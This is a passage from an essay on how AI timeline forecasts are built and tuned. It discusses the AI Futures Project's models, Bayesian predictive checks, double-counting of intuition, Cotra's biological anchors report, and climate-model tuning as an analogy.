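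Lifland's beliefs moved further. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his mid-2024 median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything as 2035. He moved it to 2032 that December, partly because early versions of the timeline model gave earlier dates than he had expected. He moved it back to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to that model, and to 2035 in November because of early results from its replacement. By this account the models did change his mind, although part of the move back to 2035 came from fixing earlier mistakes.

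Even forecasters can find it hard to tell what persuaded them. When Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he gave the benchmarks-and-gaps argument as the main reason, but added that he probably found it convincing because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown".

### Checking what a set of priors implies

Bayesian statisticians use prior predictive checks to catch parameter choices with absurd consequences. Before fitting a model to data, they draw parameter values from the ranges they have chosen, run the model, and look at the simulated results. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes this as a way to understand "the implications of the specified priors". A posterior predictive check comes later and compares the fitted model with real observations. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson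 and colleagues, 2025) describes the general aim of predictive checks as finding out whether a model reasonably represents domain knowledge, observed data or both.

A timeline model's Monte Carlo output is usually already a prior predictive distribution, meaning the distribution of dates implied by the forecaster's chosen ranges. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, enough data can overwhelm a poor prior, but here there is often no update on data, so a careless range carries straight through to the forecast. A prior predictive check is therefore more important than usual.

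Suppose a forecaster thinks that present uplift could be anywhere up to 4x and that the doubling time could be anywhere up to 10 months, and samples the two independently. Some runs will combine 4x with 10 months. That combination implies an uplift of about 2.4x in September 2025, when the heavy users at Anthropic reported a median of 1.25x, so the pair isn't defensible even though each value is by itself. The forecaster should link the two ranges so that high present uplift tends to come with fast growth.

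Statisticians don't regard it as cheating to change a model after seeing its output, as the forecaster has now done, though it sounds like what critics complain about. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (Gabry, Simpson and colleagues, 2017) treats all practical data analysis as a cycle of building, checking and expanding models. This example is honest because the forecaster rejected runs based on something they had separate reason to know about the past, and never needed to see the date of the Automated Coder.

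A forecaster could also throw out every run that reaches the Automated Coder in 2027 because 2027 feels too soon. The procedure is the same, but this forecaster has used the answer to choose the inputs. Throwing out runs in which the milestone arrived last year would be fine, since everyone knows it didn't. A forecaster who knows enough about the future date to reject runs by it hardly needs a model to estimate it, and counting the model's agreement as further support would count the same belief twice.

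*Bayesian Workflow* recommends looking for "severe tests", meaning checks that a model will probably fail if it would mislead people about the questions they care about most. For a timeline model, forecasts of the next few months are good candidates. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall AI progress by 1.7x or more in November. Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's report that autumn implied a speedup of about that size. Nobody could have known this in August, but Kokotajlo could have asked whether such a speedup would surprise him as much as a 4% chance implies. If not, he could have widened his ranges without looking at the date of the Automated Coder.

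After the report came out, Lifland and colleagues fitted their model to a 1.7x speedup in November by keeping their parameter ranges and discarding the simulated runs that did not match it. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, their name for AI able to replace the best human researchers, was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2x speedup in May, the date moved later, because growth between May and November was then slower than in most of the runs they had kept.

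This is better than filtering for a desired date, because METR based its estimate on evidence from inside Anthropic, not on the group's beliefs about 2027. But the filter kept only runs from a part of the distribution that the group had thought very unlikely, and they had given little thought to whether the rest of the model made sense there. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but could not reach a strong conclusion.

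### Persuading other people

A fitted model can persuade people honestly by letting them test their own beliefs for consistency, as the forecaster did. The group published a small app for the uplift formula. A reader who agrees with 2x, 5 months and 20x but expects no Automated Coder before 2040 has to revise some belief. They might decide that growth will slow, or reject the formula.

Most readers can't do this, because they don't know how much faster engineers at Anthropic work with AI. They are likely to take the date on trust, and they probably trust it more when it comes from a website with thousands of simulations than they would if the same person had guessed it. The forecaster gains influence, but the belief is no better supported than before.

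People can also attribute a model's output to someone who doesn't believe it. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained about coverage of its new model in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*. All four had treated its website's default date as Kokotajlo's view, although it came from Lifland's parameters. They had also compared the year that the group once thought most likely with the new model's result when every parameter is set to its median. Because the first was the group's own judgement and the second was an uncorrected model output, the gap between them doesn't measure how far anyone's forecast had moved. The group said that the site had carried a clear label, but it changed the default to Kokotajlo's parameters.

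### In the parameters or after the output?

A forecaster may run the model, check it, and still not believe the date it gives. They can then either adjust the parameters to account for the remaining disagreement or correct the date directly.

Changing a parameter makes the forecaster say which part of the world they think the model has wrong. The change also carries through to every other result, so somebody may notice if it causes problems there. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that in the spring of 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because a new AI model had impressed him. That makes sense if the new model seemed more useful than he would have expected at its measured horizon, because a shorter horizon may then be enough. If he only felt that everything was closer, the required horizon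 was the wrong place to record that feeling.

A parameter is hard to check or dispute when it stands for several things at once. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update also included a forecast from AI companies' revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year for several years, but the project set the current growth rate at five- to sevenfold because it expected a slowdown soon. The equation left out other influences on revenue, such as profit margins on running the models, and the project wrote that it tried to allow for these "by our choice of parameter values". So the number labelled as current growth also contains a forecast and some allowance for missing factors. A reader who compares it with company accounts will think it is a mistake, and a reader who disagrees only about margins has no separate number to change.

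Correcting a model's output suits doubts about the model itself. In April 2025, Lifland's median was 2030, although his parameters gave December 2028. He later explained in the AI Futures Project's account that he had allowed for the model being muddled, using a poor framework or missing something, and that other ways of forecasting pointed to later dates. These reasons weren't beliefs about a parameter, so if he had lengthened a doubling time until the model returned 2030, he would have been claiming to know something about doubling times that he didn't know.

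By January 2026 he was correcting the replacement model's output in both directions. His median for the Automated Coder was a year and a half later than the model's. His median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was a year and a half earlier, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. A reader can accept one of these corrections and reject the other.

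A forecaster can also test corrections for consistency, even vague ones. In August 2026, Halstead cut the model's 70% chance by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. His figures can be read as a weighted average of the model and some other view. If he gave the model two-thirds of the weight, the other view's probabilities must be about 40% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, since two-thirds of 70 plus one-third of 40 is 60. If he gave the model four-fifths, they must be about 20% and 40%. Halstead did not describe his correction this way. He listed considerations in both directions, including unknown factors, which should make the date later, and faster growth in computing spending than the model's inputs assumed, which should make it earlier. But anyone making a correction can ask which alternative view it implies, and whether they know anybody who holds it.

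For the later stage, from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts, he wrote his corrections as rules and applied them to every simulated run. One rule randomly set the stage's maximum length to two years, five years, ten years or no limit, to allow for faster hardware production. Another gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, in case real research has bottlenecks that the equations miss. The numbers are guesses, but the AI Futures Project published them, and the rules don't change what the original parameters mean.

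The best-known evidence on whether corrections of this kind make forecasts more accurate comes from supply chains. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. At each company, software forecast product demand and planners then adjusted the figures by hand, so the researchers could compare both versions with actual demand. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Planners who raised a forecast were much less likely to improve it than planners who lowered it, and more often moved it in the wrong direction, which looks like optimism.

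Those success rates do not transfer to AI timelines, because the planners corrected similar forecasts repeatedly and could see the results, while an Automated Coder will arrive at most once. The pattern is still useful as a warning. Large adjustments may have done better because planners made them when they had specific information that the software lacked, such as a coming promotion. Lifland's allowance for shortages of training data is somewhat similar, but his allowance for mistakes he had not found rests on no such information and could just as easily move the forecast in the wrong direction.

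The correction may well have gone in the wrong direction. Lifland had defended his later dates by saying that 2030 looked better than the old model's output. But in November 2026 he and his colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone than the superhuman coder, during 2027. If they are right, the uncorrected output was closer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that milestone in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's intuition in December 2025 was that events were only a year or two behind the *AI 2027* story. He mostly set that intuition aside in favor of the model, but it looks better now than it did then.

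## Can a model fitted to a belief be evidence for that belief?

Suppose a forecaster believes that the Automated Coder will arrive by the end of 2028, builds a timeline model, and gets a date in 2028. Whether this should make anyone more confident in the belief depends on what the model would have returned if the belief were false. If the forecaster would have kept adjusting the parameters until the model returned 2028, the result provides no information about AI, because it would have been the same whether the belief was true or false.

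Bayes' rule puts this exactly:

odds after seeing the output = odds before × [ P(output if the belief is true) ÷ P(output if the belief is false) ]

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and an honestly calibrated model has a 60% chance of returning a date by the end of 2028 if the milestone is coming by then and a 20% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 3, so the reader should move from 50% to 75%. If the author would have tuned the model to 2028 regardless, both probabilities are 100% and the ratio is 1, so the reader should stay at 50%.

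Most readers don't know whether an author tuned the model or calibrated it honestly. If they think the two are equally likely, the two probabilities become 80% and 60%, the ratio falls to 1.33, and they should move only to 57%. If they think tuning is 80% likely, they should move only to 52%.

The result is different when the output contradicts the author's belief. Suppose readers know that the author believes in 2028, and the model returns a later date. An honest model would return a later date 40% of the time if 2028 is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. A tuned model would never do so, so the chance of tuning multiplies both probabilities equally and cancels out. A reader who gave 2028 a 50% chance should lower it to 33%, however much they suspected tuning. Results that surprise a model's author therefore deserve more weight, as when early versions of the *AI 2027* model surprised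 Lifland in 2024. This reasoning works only if the reader knows which date the author wanted, and an author can also tune to a colleague's date.

### Who wrote the bottom line?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, addressed this question with a story in *The Bottom Line* (2007). One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a clever arguer, who writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a page and then fills the space above with signs that favour box B. Every sign may be genuine, but the conclusion is evidence only of who paid more, because that is how the arguer chose it. A curious inquirer instead lists the signs on both boxes before writing down a probability, so different signs would have led to a different probability.

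Yudkowsky argues that a conclusion is only as reliable as the process that actually produced it. If a forecaster chose a date by intuition, the date is as reliable as that intuition. Adding equations afterwards cannot make the date more reliable, though it doesn't make it wrong either.

*Against the Bottom Line* objects that nobody reasons like the curious inquirer. People reach a conclusion by intuition, look for an argument that supports it, and then check the argument. On this account, bias enters mostly during the checking, when people stop too early because they like the answer. That seems a fair description of how people build timeline models, and it is consistent with the likelihood-ratio argument. A forecaster can start from 2028 and still produce evidence if the checking could have forced them to change the date.

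The blogger dkl9 (2023) raised a different objection in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*. Arguing convincingly for something false is often hard, and if it is harder than arguing for something true, success is some evidence. The uplift formula from August 2026 is an example. To get a date at the end of 2027, an author needs a doubling time close to what Anthropic's staff surveys imply. Getting the end of 2040 with Kokotajlo's other two numbers requires a doubling time of about 41 months, which would be hard to defend given the surveys. A successful fit is therefore only weak evidence about which of the easily reached dates is right, but the difficulty of fitting 2040 counts somewhat against that date.

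Authors can also mislead with accurate inputs. In a follow-up, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky imagined an arguer who must tell the truth but may leave things out. A forecaster could mislead this way about present uplift by citing only METR's 1.04x or only Anthropic's 4x. A reader who sees all the estimates can weigh them without trusting the author's selection, so it helps that Kokotajlo discussed low and high figures before settling on 2x.

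Yudkowsky meant this argument mainly as a caution about one's own thinking, and he warned against turning it on other people too freely. Saying that an opponent is only arguing cleverly is itself a clever way to defend whatever one already believes. Someone who dismisses every early forecast as tuned has also chosen a conclusion before weighing the evidence.

### Counting the same belief twice

Real models usually mix belief and evidence. Suppose a forecaster's gut date is 2028, and evidence that owes nothing to the gut points to 2036. The forecaster sets some parameters from the evidence and others by feel, and the output ends up as 75% gut and 25% evidence:

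0.75 × 2028 + 0.25 × 2036 = 2030

The forecaster now has a gut date of 2028 and a model output of 2030, and averages them to 2029 as if they were independent. Because the model output already includes the gut date, the gut date gets 87.5% of the weight in the final date (50% directly and 37.5% through the model), and the evidence gets only 12.5%. To weight gut and evidence equally, the forecaster should have averaged the gut date of 2028 with the evidence-based date of 2036, which gives 2032.

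The mistake also makes the forecast look more precise than it is. Suppose a gut estimate and an estimate from the evidence each have a standard deviation of four years, with independent errors. Averaging them correctly reduces the standard deviation to 2.8 years. A forecaster who instead averages the gut estimate and the model's output as if they were independent will calculate 2.5 years, when the true figure is 3.5.

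A forecaster who knew how much of the output came from evidence and how much from intuition could work out the date the evidence alone supports. If the gut date is 2028, the output is 2030, and evidence supplied a quarter of the output, the evidence alone must point to 2036. If evidence supplied half of the output, it points to 2032, and if it supplied a tenth, to 2048. The same two published dates are compatible with all three. Authors rarely know the proportion themselves, because it depends on many small choices, some of which they didn't notice making.

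One reader of *The Bottom Line* described a similar case, in which someone starts with a tentative answer of 65, would have reached 45 without bias, and ends up at 55. The reader thought that repeated rounds could eventually remove the bias. That can happen if each round brings new evidence. Otherwise, repetition creates a new error, because the forecaster counts the same evidence again each time. If the forecaster takes 2029 as a new gut date, refits the model and averages again, the forecast moves to just under 2030. By the sixth round it has passed 2032, and it keeps approaching 2036.

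Readers also double-count when they average several forecasters' dates. Kokotajlo's doubling time already reflects Lifland's impression of the trend, so averaging their two dates counts some of that impression twice.

Readers can use parts of even a heavily fitted model without accepting its predicted date. METR's experiments and Anthropic's surveys would have come out differently if AI had been less useful to programmers, so they are evidence regardless of who puts them into a model. The equations also show how the inputs affect the date. With Kokotajlo's values of 2x and 20x, every extra month of doubling time delays the Automated Coder by 4.25 months. This holds whatever date the author hoped for, though the author may have chosen the equation with a date in mind.

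The forecaster's gut date is also evidence if they have a good track record. Their intuition comes from years of watching AI, and it would probably be different if AI had developed differently. A reader who had never heard the forecaster's opinion can learn it from a fitted model and reasonably update on it. The reader should give it the same weight as the forecaster's considered guess, and shouldn't count the model and the guess as separate evidence.

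### The biological anchors report

Well before *AI 2027*, people complained that timeline models returned convenient dates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match the human brain, how many examples it would need to learn from, and so how much computation training it would take. Then she projected when somebody could afford that computation, given cheaper chips, rising spending and better algorithms.

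Nobody knew which biological comparison was right, so Cotra took a weighted average of several. The most extreme was the computation done by all animal brains over all of evolution. According to Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors* (2022), she arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the report's whole method was invalid. He thought an AI uses computation so differently from a brain that the brain's computation is no better a basis for predicting when AGI will arrive than its 20 watts of power consumption. In his view, estimating the wrong quantity in several ways made the result look more authoritative without making it more accurate.

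Yudkowsky also found the date suspicious. Charles Platt had observed, half in jest, that AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away, and Cotra's 2020 report had a median of about 2050. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character explains that the model has a parameter for better algorithms, which halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky's character says he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had let the model hit thirty years so exactly.

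Yudkowsky had no direct evidence that Cotra had adjusted anything to get 2050. The coincidence is weak evidence that she did, because a steered model would land near thirty years more often than an honest one. But other people got different dates from the same report. Kokotajlo later recalled changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. So the model didn't force its users to a comfortable thirty years, but it also didn't constrain the date much if two careful people could get answers twenty years apart.

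Yudkowsky put this question to Kokotajlo in December 2025, after *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, in which he again attacked Open Philanthropy's long timelines as "invalidly arrived-at" and said they had controlled its funding. If biological anchors could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, he asked, why not admit that the intuition comes first and the parameters are chosen to fit it? Kokotajlo answered that he thought playing with the model had changed his intuitions rather than the reverse, though this was hard to establish. He readily agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said he embraced doing so himself because a model helped him articulate and refine his intuitions and sometimes changed them.

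### Bounding the date

Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy, defended the report on different grounds. He had set out his view for sceptics before Yudkowsky's dialogue appeared, and he repeated it in response. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he contrasted climate models, which try to include every major factor and predict a specific temperature, with Cotra's model, which leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, such as new designs and shortages of training data. He agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI the way the model assumed.

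He thought the report was useful for judging which dates would be surprising. It projected that by 2060 companies could afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and by then they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would therefore be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by that date. This sort of argument still holds despite many errors in the parameters, because it needs only one affordable route to AI, and a cheaper route would bring the date forward.

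Turning the bound into a probability took more judgement. Karnofsky wrote that mild surprise normally meant a probability of 60% to 65% for him, but that he had lowered it to about 50% because a forecast like this carried a burden of proof. He disclosed the adjustment, so readers can accept or reject it. However, it moves the forecast later for a reason unrelated to computing power, and an adjustment like this can easily let a sense of what sounds respectable influence the number.

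The bound also constrains late dates much more than early ones. If AI is affordable by 2060 through one route, a forecast of 2100 becomes harder to believe, but somebody could still find a cheaper route by 2030. Karnofsky nevertheless set limits for early dates. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more and said he would not have much sympathy for anyone who put it above 50%. He based the upper limit on the number of uncertain things that would have to go right, and it has held up less well than his claim about 2060.

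### What happened to the forecast

By 2026 few people who followed the subject still expected transformative AI to arrive in the 2050s. Cotra had moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traced most of the error to a single parameter, the yearly gain in training efficiency from better algorithms. Cotra had assumed about 30%, and the research group Epoch AI later estimated about 200%. Once growth in computing power is included, Cotra's figures implied that effective computation would grow by a factor of 3.6 each year, and Epoch's figures imply a factor of 10.7. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's extended version of the model, it returned 2030.

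Alexander worked on *AI 2027*, so he has an interest in defending this kind of forecasting, but the calculation supports his main point. The equations gave a useful answer once someone measured the inputs. Epoch did not produce its estimates to justify 2030, but anyone who reran the model in 2025 would have known that 2030 was a popular answer.

It is harder to tell whether Cotra chose the bad parameter to fit a belief she already held. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers could improve faster on a narrow, well-defined task. She also wrote that she had done "very little research" into the trend and that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment.

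A rough calculation shows how much that judgement mattered. Alexander describes the model as crossing about twelve orders of magnitude of computation, which takes nearly 22 years at a constant 3.6x a year. If Cotra had kept the 68% from the study, growth would have been about 4.7x a year and the same increase would have taken 18 years. At 10.7x it takes just under 12. So even if she chose her adjustment to fit a prior belief, it accounts for less than four years of the ten-year error. Most of the rest came from relying on a study of an easy task, where researchers had already found the big improvements, and from computing power growing faster than she expected.

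One reader of Alexander's retrospective suggested that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's conclusion beforehand. If she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, the reader argued, she would have changed something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. Alexander replied that the details had made him doubt this, because she had little choice of data. The reader answered that she had found several other ways to shorten her forecast in 2022. For example, she began to count AI as transformative once it could automate most AI research, a lower requirement than automating science in general. She had also attributed the changes mainly to thinking and conversation rather than events, and the changes went in the same direction as opinion around her.

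The right question is what Cotra would have published in 2020 if the evidence had been different. Nobody can test that now, and honest forecasters also revise their forecasts after more thought.

Replies to Yudkowsky's post give some evidence of which dates were comfortable at the time. One described a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which eight staff members drew their probability curves without seeing each other's. The median of their medians was 2034. Another gave a commenter's impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. If so, wanting to agree with close colleagues would have pulled her towards an earlier date.

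Respectable opinion outside the field would have pushed the forecast in the other direction. On LessWrong, a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed out that Cotra had projected billion-dollar training runs by 2025. Two years later, superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate predictions, expected the largest training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million. On spending, at least, Cotra's forecast was far higher than most people would have found comfortable, and much closer to the truth.

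Yudkowsky, her critic, also has a mixed record. He was right that 2050 was too late. But he suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stop paying off at about the level of GPT-4, and he expected that a new paradigm might well overtake deep learning. Alexander concluded in 2026 that no such shift had happened. Yudkowsky had reasoned that AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning worked quickly or because something replaced it, and so far the progress has come from deep learning.

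Cotra's errors have continued to go in one direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her software engineering forecasts from that January "already feel much too conservative". A reader who knows this can shift her next forecast earlier and still learn from it. This correction wouldn't work for a forecaster whose errors were random, or one who never published anything specific enough to be wrong.

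### Tuning to the past and tuning to the future

Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that many experts had worked on climate modelling for decades, whereas the biological anchors method had little history. Climate modellers also have long experience of tuning their models, and they discuss it openly.

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes that are often about 100 kilometres wide, far too large to represent individual clouds. Modellers therefore approximate clouds with formulas, which have parameters for things like how readily cloud droplets turn into rain. They can't measure the right parameter values for boxes of that size, so they adjust the parameters until the model matches the observed climate. One main target is the balance between the sunlight that the Earth absorbs and the heat that it sends back into space.

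In *Tuning the climate of a global model*, Mauritsen and colleagues (2012) described how they tuned their climate model at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. They also tuned it in three other plausible ways and found that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, varied less than they had expected. In *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, Hourdin and colleagues (2017) surveyed practice across modelling groups. They thought modellers had not told outsiders enough about tuning, and recommended that groups document their methods.

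The most disputed tuning target is past warming. A model that reproduces the past century's temperatures is less impressive if somebody adjusted it to do so. A model with too much warming from carbon dioxide and too much cooling from air pollution may also match the past because the two errors cancel out, and still get the future wrong. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) openly tuned a later version of the Max Planck model to have a climate sensitivity of about 3°C so that it would match the temperature record. They acknowledged that such a match is never a purely empirical result, since modellers know the right answer before they start.

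*Why Can't We Hypothesize After the Fact?* opens by quoting Richard Feynman's rule that a good theory should fit the facts that suggested it and also make "something else come out right, in addition". For a climate model, the additional result could be rainfall patterns or the cooling after a volcanic eruption, if nobody tuned the model to them.

A climate model tuned to past temperatures can no longer be tested against them, but the tuning puts information about the world into the model. If the Earth had warmed half as much, the modellers would have chosen different parameters and the model would have projected a different future. A timeline model gains information in the same way when it is tuned to METR's past time horizons or to a measured speedup. Its match to those figures is not evidence that the model is right, but the tuning makes its forecast better informed.

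A forecaster who tunes a model to a future date is fitting it to their own belief, because there is no observation to fit it to. The tuning therefore adds only the information already in that belief. If the world had been different in a way the forecaster hadn't noticed, the model would have returned the same date. In the code, tuning to a belief can look identical to tuning to an observation, because both change a number.

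Timeline modellers are also worse placed than climate modellers when they tune to the past. Climate modellers have many atmospheric measurements of different kinds and can set some aside for testing. The *AI 2027* forecasters had more parameters than METR's graph had data points, so although a backcast could have ruled out some settings, many others would have passed.

### A model that can return any answer

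The economist Robert Pindyck made much the same complaint about integrated assessment models, which combine a simple climate model with a model of the economy. Governments have used them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), Pindyck answered the title's question with "Very little". William Nordhaus's results were consistent with a cost of around $20 a ton or less, and Nicholas Stern's with more than $200. Pindyck attributed the gap to their inputs, especially the discount rate, which sets how much less future harm counts than present harm. If they had swapped inputs, Nordhaus would have got a high figure and Stern a low one.

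In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017), Pindyck argued that a modeller can get almost any result they want. He also rejected the usual remedy, a Monte Carlo simulation, because if nobody knows the right value for a parameter, nobody knows the right range either, and thousands of runs only make the guess look scientific. The same objection applies to AI timeline models, most of which use these simulations.

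John Weyant, who ran Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum, defended the models in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017). He argued that they are mainly useful for showing how parts of the problem interact and for comparing policies under stated assumptions, more than for producing any single number. Pindyck's own example partly supports him. People could see that Nordhaus and Stern disagreed largely about the discount rate because both had written down their models. If they had only announced $20 and $200, nobody could have known why they disagreed.

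But Weyant's defence covers only claims of the form "if these assumptions hold, this follows". Governments wanted one number for the social cost of carbon, and most readers of a timeline model want one date. Pindyck proposed asking experts directly how likely a catastrophe was and what it would take to avert one. He thought this at least made clear that the answer was opinion. Yudkowsky was asking Kokotajlo to admit the same thing.

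## How far can defensible choices move the forecast date?

Pindyck complained that modellers in his field could get almost any result they wanted. Anyone can check how far this is true of a timeline model by varying its inputs within a range an informed person might defend and seeing how much the date moves. In the time-horizon method of the April 2025 model, one input had an especially large effect, and the forecasters had little more than intuition to base it on.

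### The superexponential curve

In the model's superexponential runs, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. Call the length of the first doubling T, and let d be the fraction of the previous doubling's time that each new one takes, so here d is 0.9. The doublings take T, Td, Td² and so on, and the first n of them add up to:

time for n doublings = T × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d)

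When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so even infinitely many doublings take a finite time:

time to an infinite time horizon = T ÷ (1 − d)

The forecasters' central estimate for T was 4.5 months. With d at 0.90, the curve reaches infinity 45 months after April 2025, at the start of 2029. With d at 0.92 it takes 56 months, and with 0.95 it takes 90, or until late 2032. When titotal calculated the time horizon for 2030 with d at 0.90, the result was a complex number, because the curve reaches infinity before then. The formula could still be a fair approximation over a shorter period, and the model needed it only up to the horizon of a superhuman coder.

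The next table gives the months needed to reach each forecaster's threshold from a horizon of 15 minutes, before any speedup from AI-assisted research.

| d | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 24 | 28 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.92 | 32 | 42 | 56 |
| 0.95 | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 1 (exponential) | 45 | 73 | never |

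Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. With steady doubling, that difference moves the forecast date by 28 months, but with d at 0.90 it moves it by only 8. The faster the curve steepens, the less the forecast depends on the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and the more it depends on d.

A forecaster could add 14 months to Lifland's date by changing d from 0.90 to 0.95. To object, a reader would need to know whether going from 100-year to 500-year tasks is about twelve times easier than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks, or only about three times easier, and nobody has measured that. The original simulations used exactly 0.90 in every superexponential run, so the published spread of dates left out the uncertainty about d. Lifland added a range for d in the next version, and the December 2025 model has a median of 0.92, which he chose partly using blind estimates.

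The starting horizon doesn't appear in T ÷ (1 − d). titotal pointed out that an AI limited to nanosecond tasks in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029, even if that required a horizon of a trillion years. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. By the formula, starting 60 billion times lower adds 36 doublings and delays Lifland's threshold by only 8 months.

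The group answered that nobody should lower the starting horizon without also raising T. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, then a less capable AI must have slower doublings, and the whole curve should shift to the right. The group's own example, a horizon of one millisecond, is almost 20 doublings below 15 minutes. Going back that far with d at 0.90 multiplies the doubling time by 8, from 4.5 months to 36, so the horizon reaches infinity in 30 years instead of less than four.

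This answers the nanosecond problem well. It also means that a forecaster cannot defensibly adjust each parameter separately, which leaves less room for tuning than the number of parameters suggests, although it doesn't help settle d.

### Six futures from one graph

In a test by titotal, two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's past time horizons almost equally well. One was the superexponential curve without any speedup from AI research. In its best fit, the first doubling takes 4.6 months and each later doubling is 8.4% shorter than the one before, so the curve reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. The other, which titotal named "quadexp", is an exponential with a squared term added to the exponent, so it steepens gently and never reaches infinity. By 2030, the first curve gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months.

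titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, and worked out when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Curve | What its defender has to argue | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time, and the earliest data don't count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| April 2025 model, superexponential, with Jurkovic's parameters | Each doubling takes 10% less time, and AI speeds up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
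| New normal | The faster doubling of 2024–2025 will last | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth will keep steepening gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The long-run trend will continue | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Progress will level off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

The group agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it "would have been very at home on our own blog". titotal concluded from it that *AI 2027* had picked one narrow slice of the possibilities without showing that it was the right one, while the group concluded that people should write out more possible futures in detail.

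titotal endorsed none of the six, and they are not equally defensible. The hyperexponential curve works only if its defender throws out inconvenient data, and titotal admitted that the 10-hour ceiling was arbitrary. Without those two, the dates still run from mid-2026 to 2035. Time has since narrowed the range in a way that the 2025 data could not. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues were still forecasting the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder, so the two fastest curves had already gone wrong or were about to.

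The choice of equations can also move the date by years, even when the same people build both models. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model, and its median for full automation of coding moved later by roughly three to five years. The group attributed this mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and said that changes to the model had shifted its views more than new evidence had. Some of those changes corrected mistakes, so the shift doesn't reflect defensible choices alone. Still, readers of the April model could not have told from its spread of dates that modelling this one process differently would move the median so much.

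### Would a smaller model help?

Thomas Kwa objected that the December model has 33 parameters and is too sensitive to one of them, its version of d, which applies to progress in computing power and efficiency instead of time. In the research note for METR that introduced his own simpler model, Kwa wrote that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspected that time horizon is "too poorly defined to nail down this parameter".

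One of the model's authors replied that the range was even wider, because the model also accepts values above 1, which can push the date arbitrarily far into the future. A value of exactly 1 gave 2035 with this author's other settings, but a reader who set it to 1 on the website got 2042. The effect of the most disputed parameter therefore depends heavily on the others and can't be stated as a single number.

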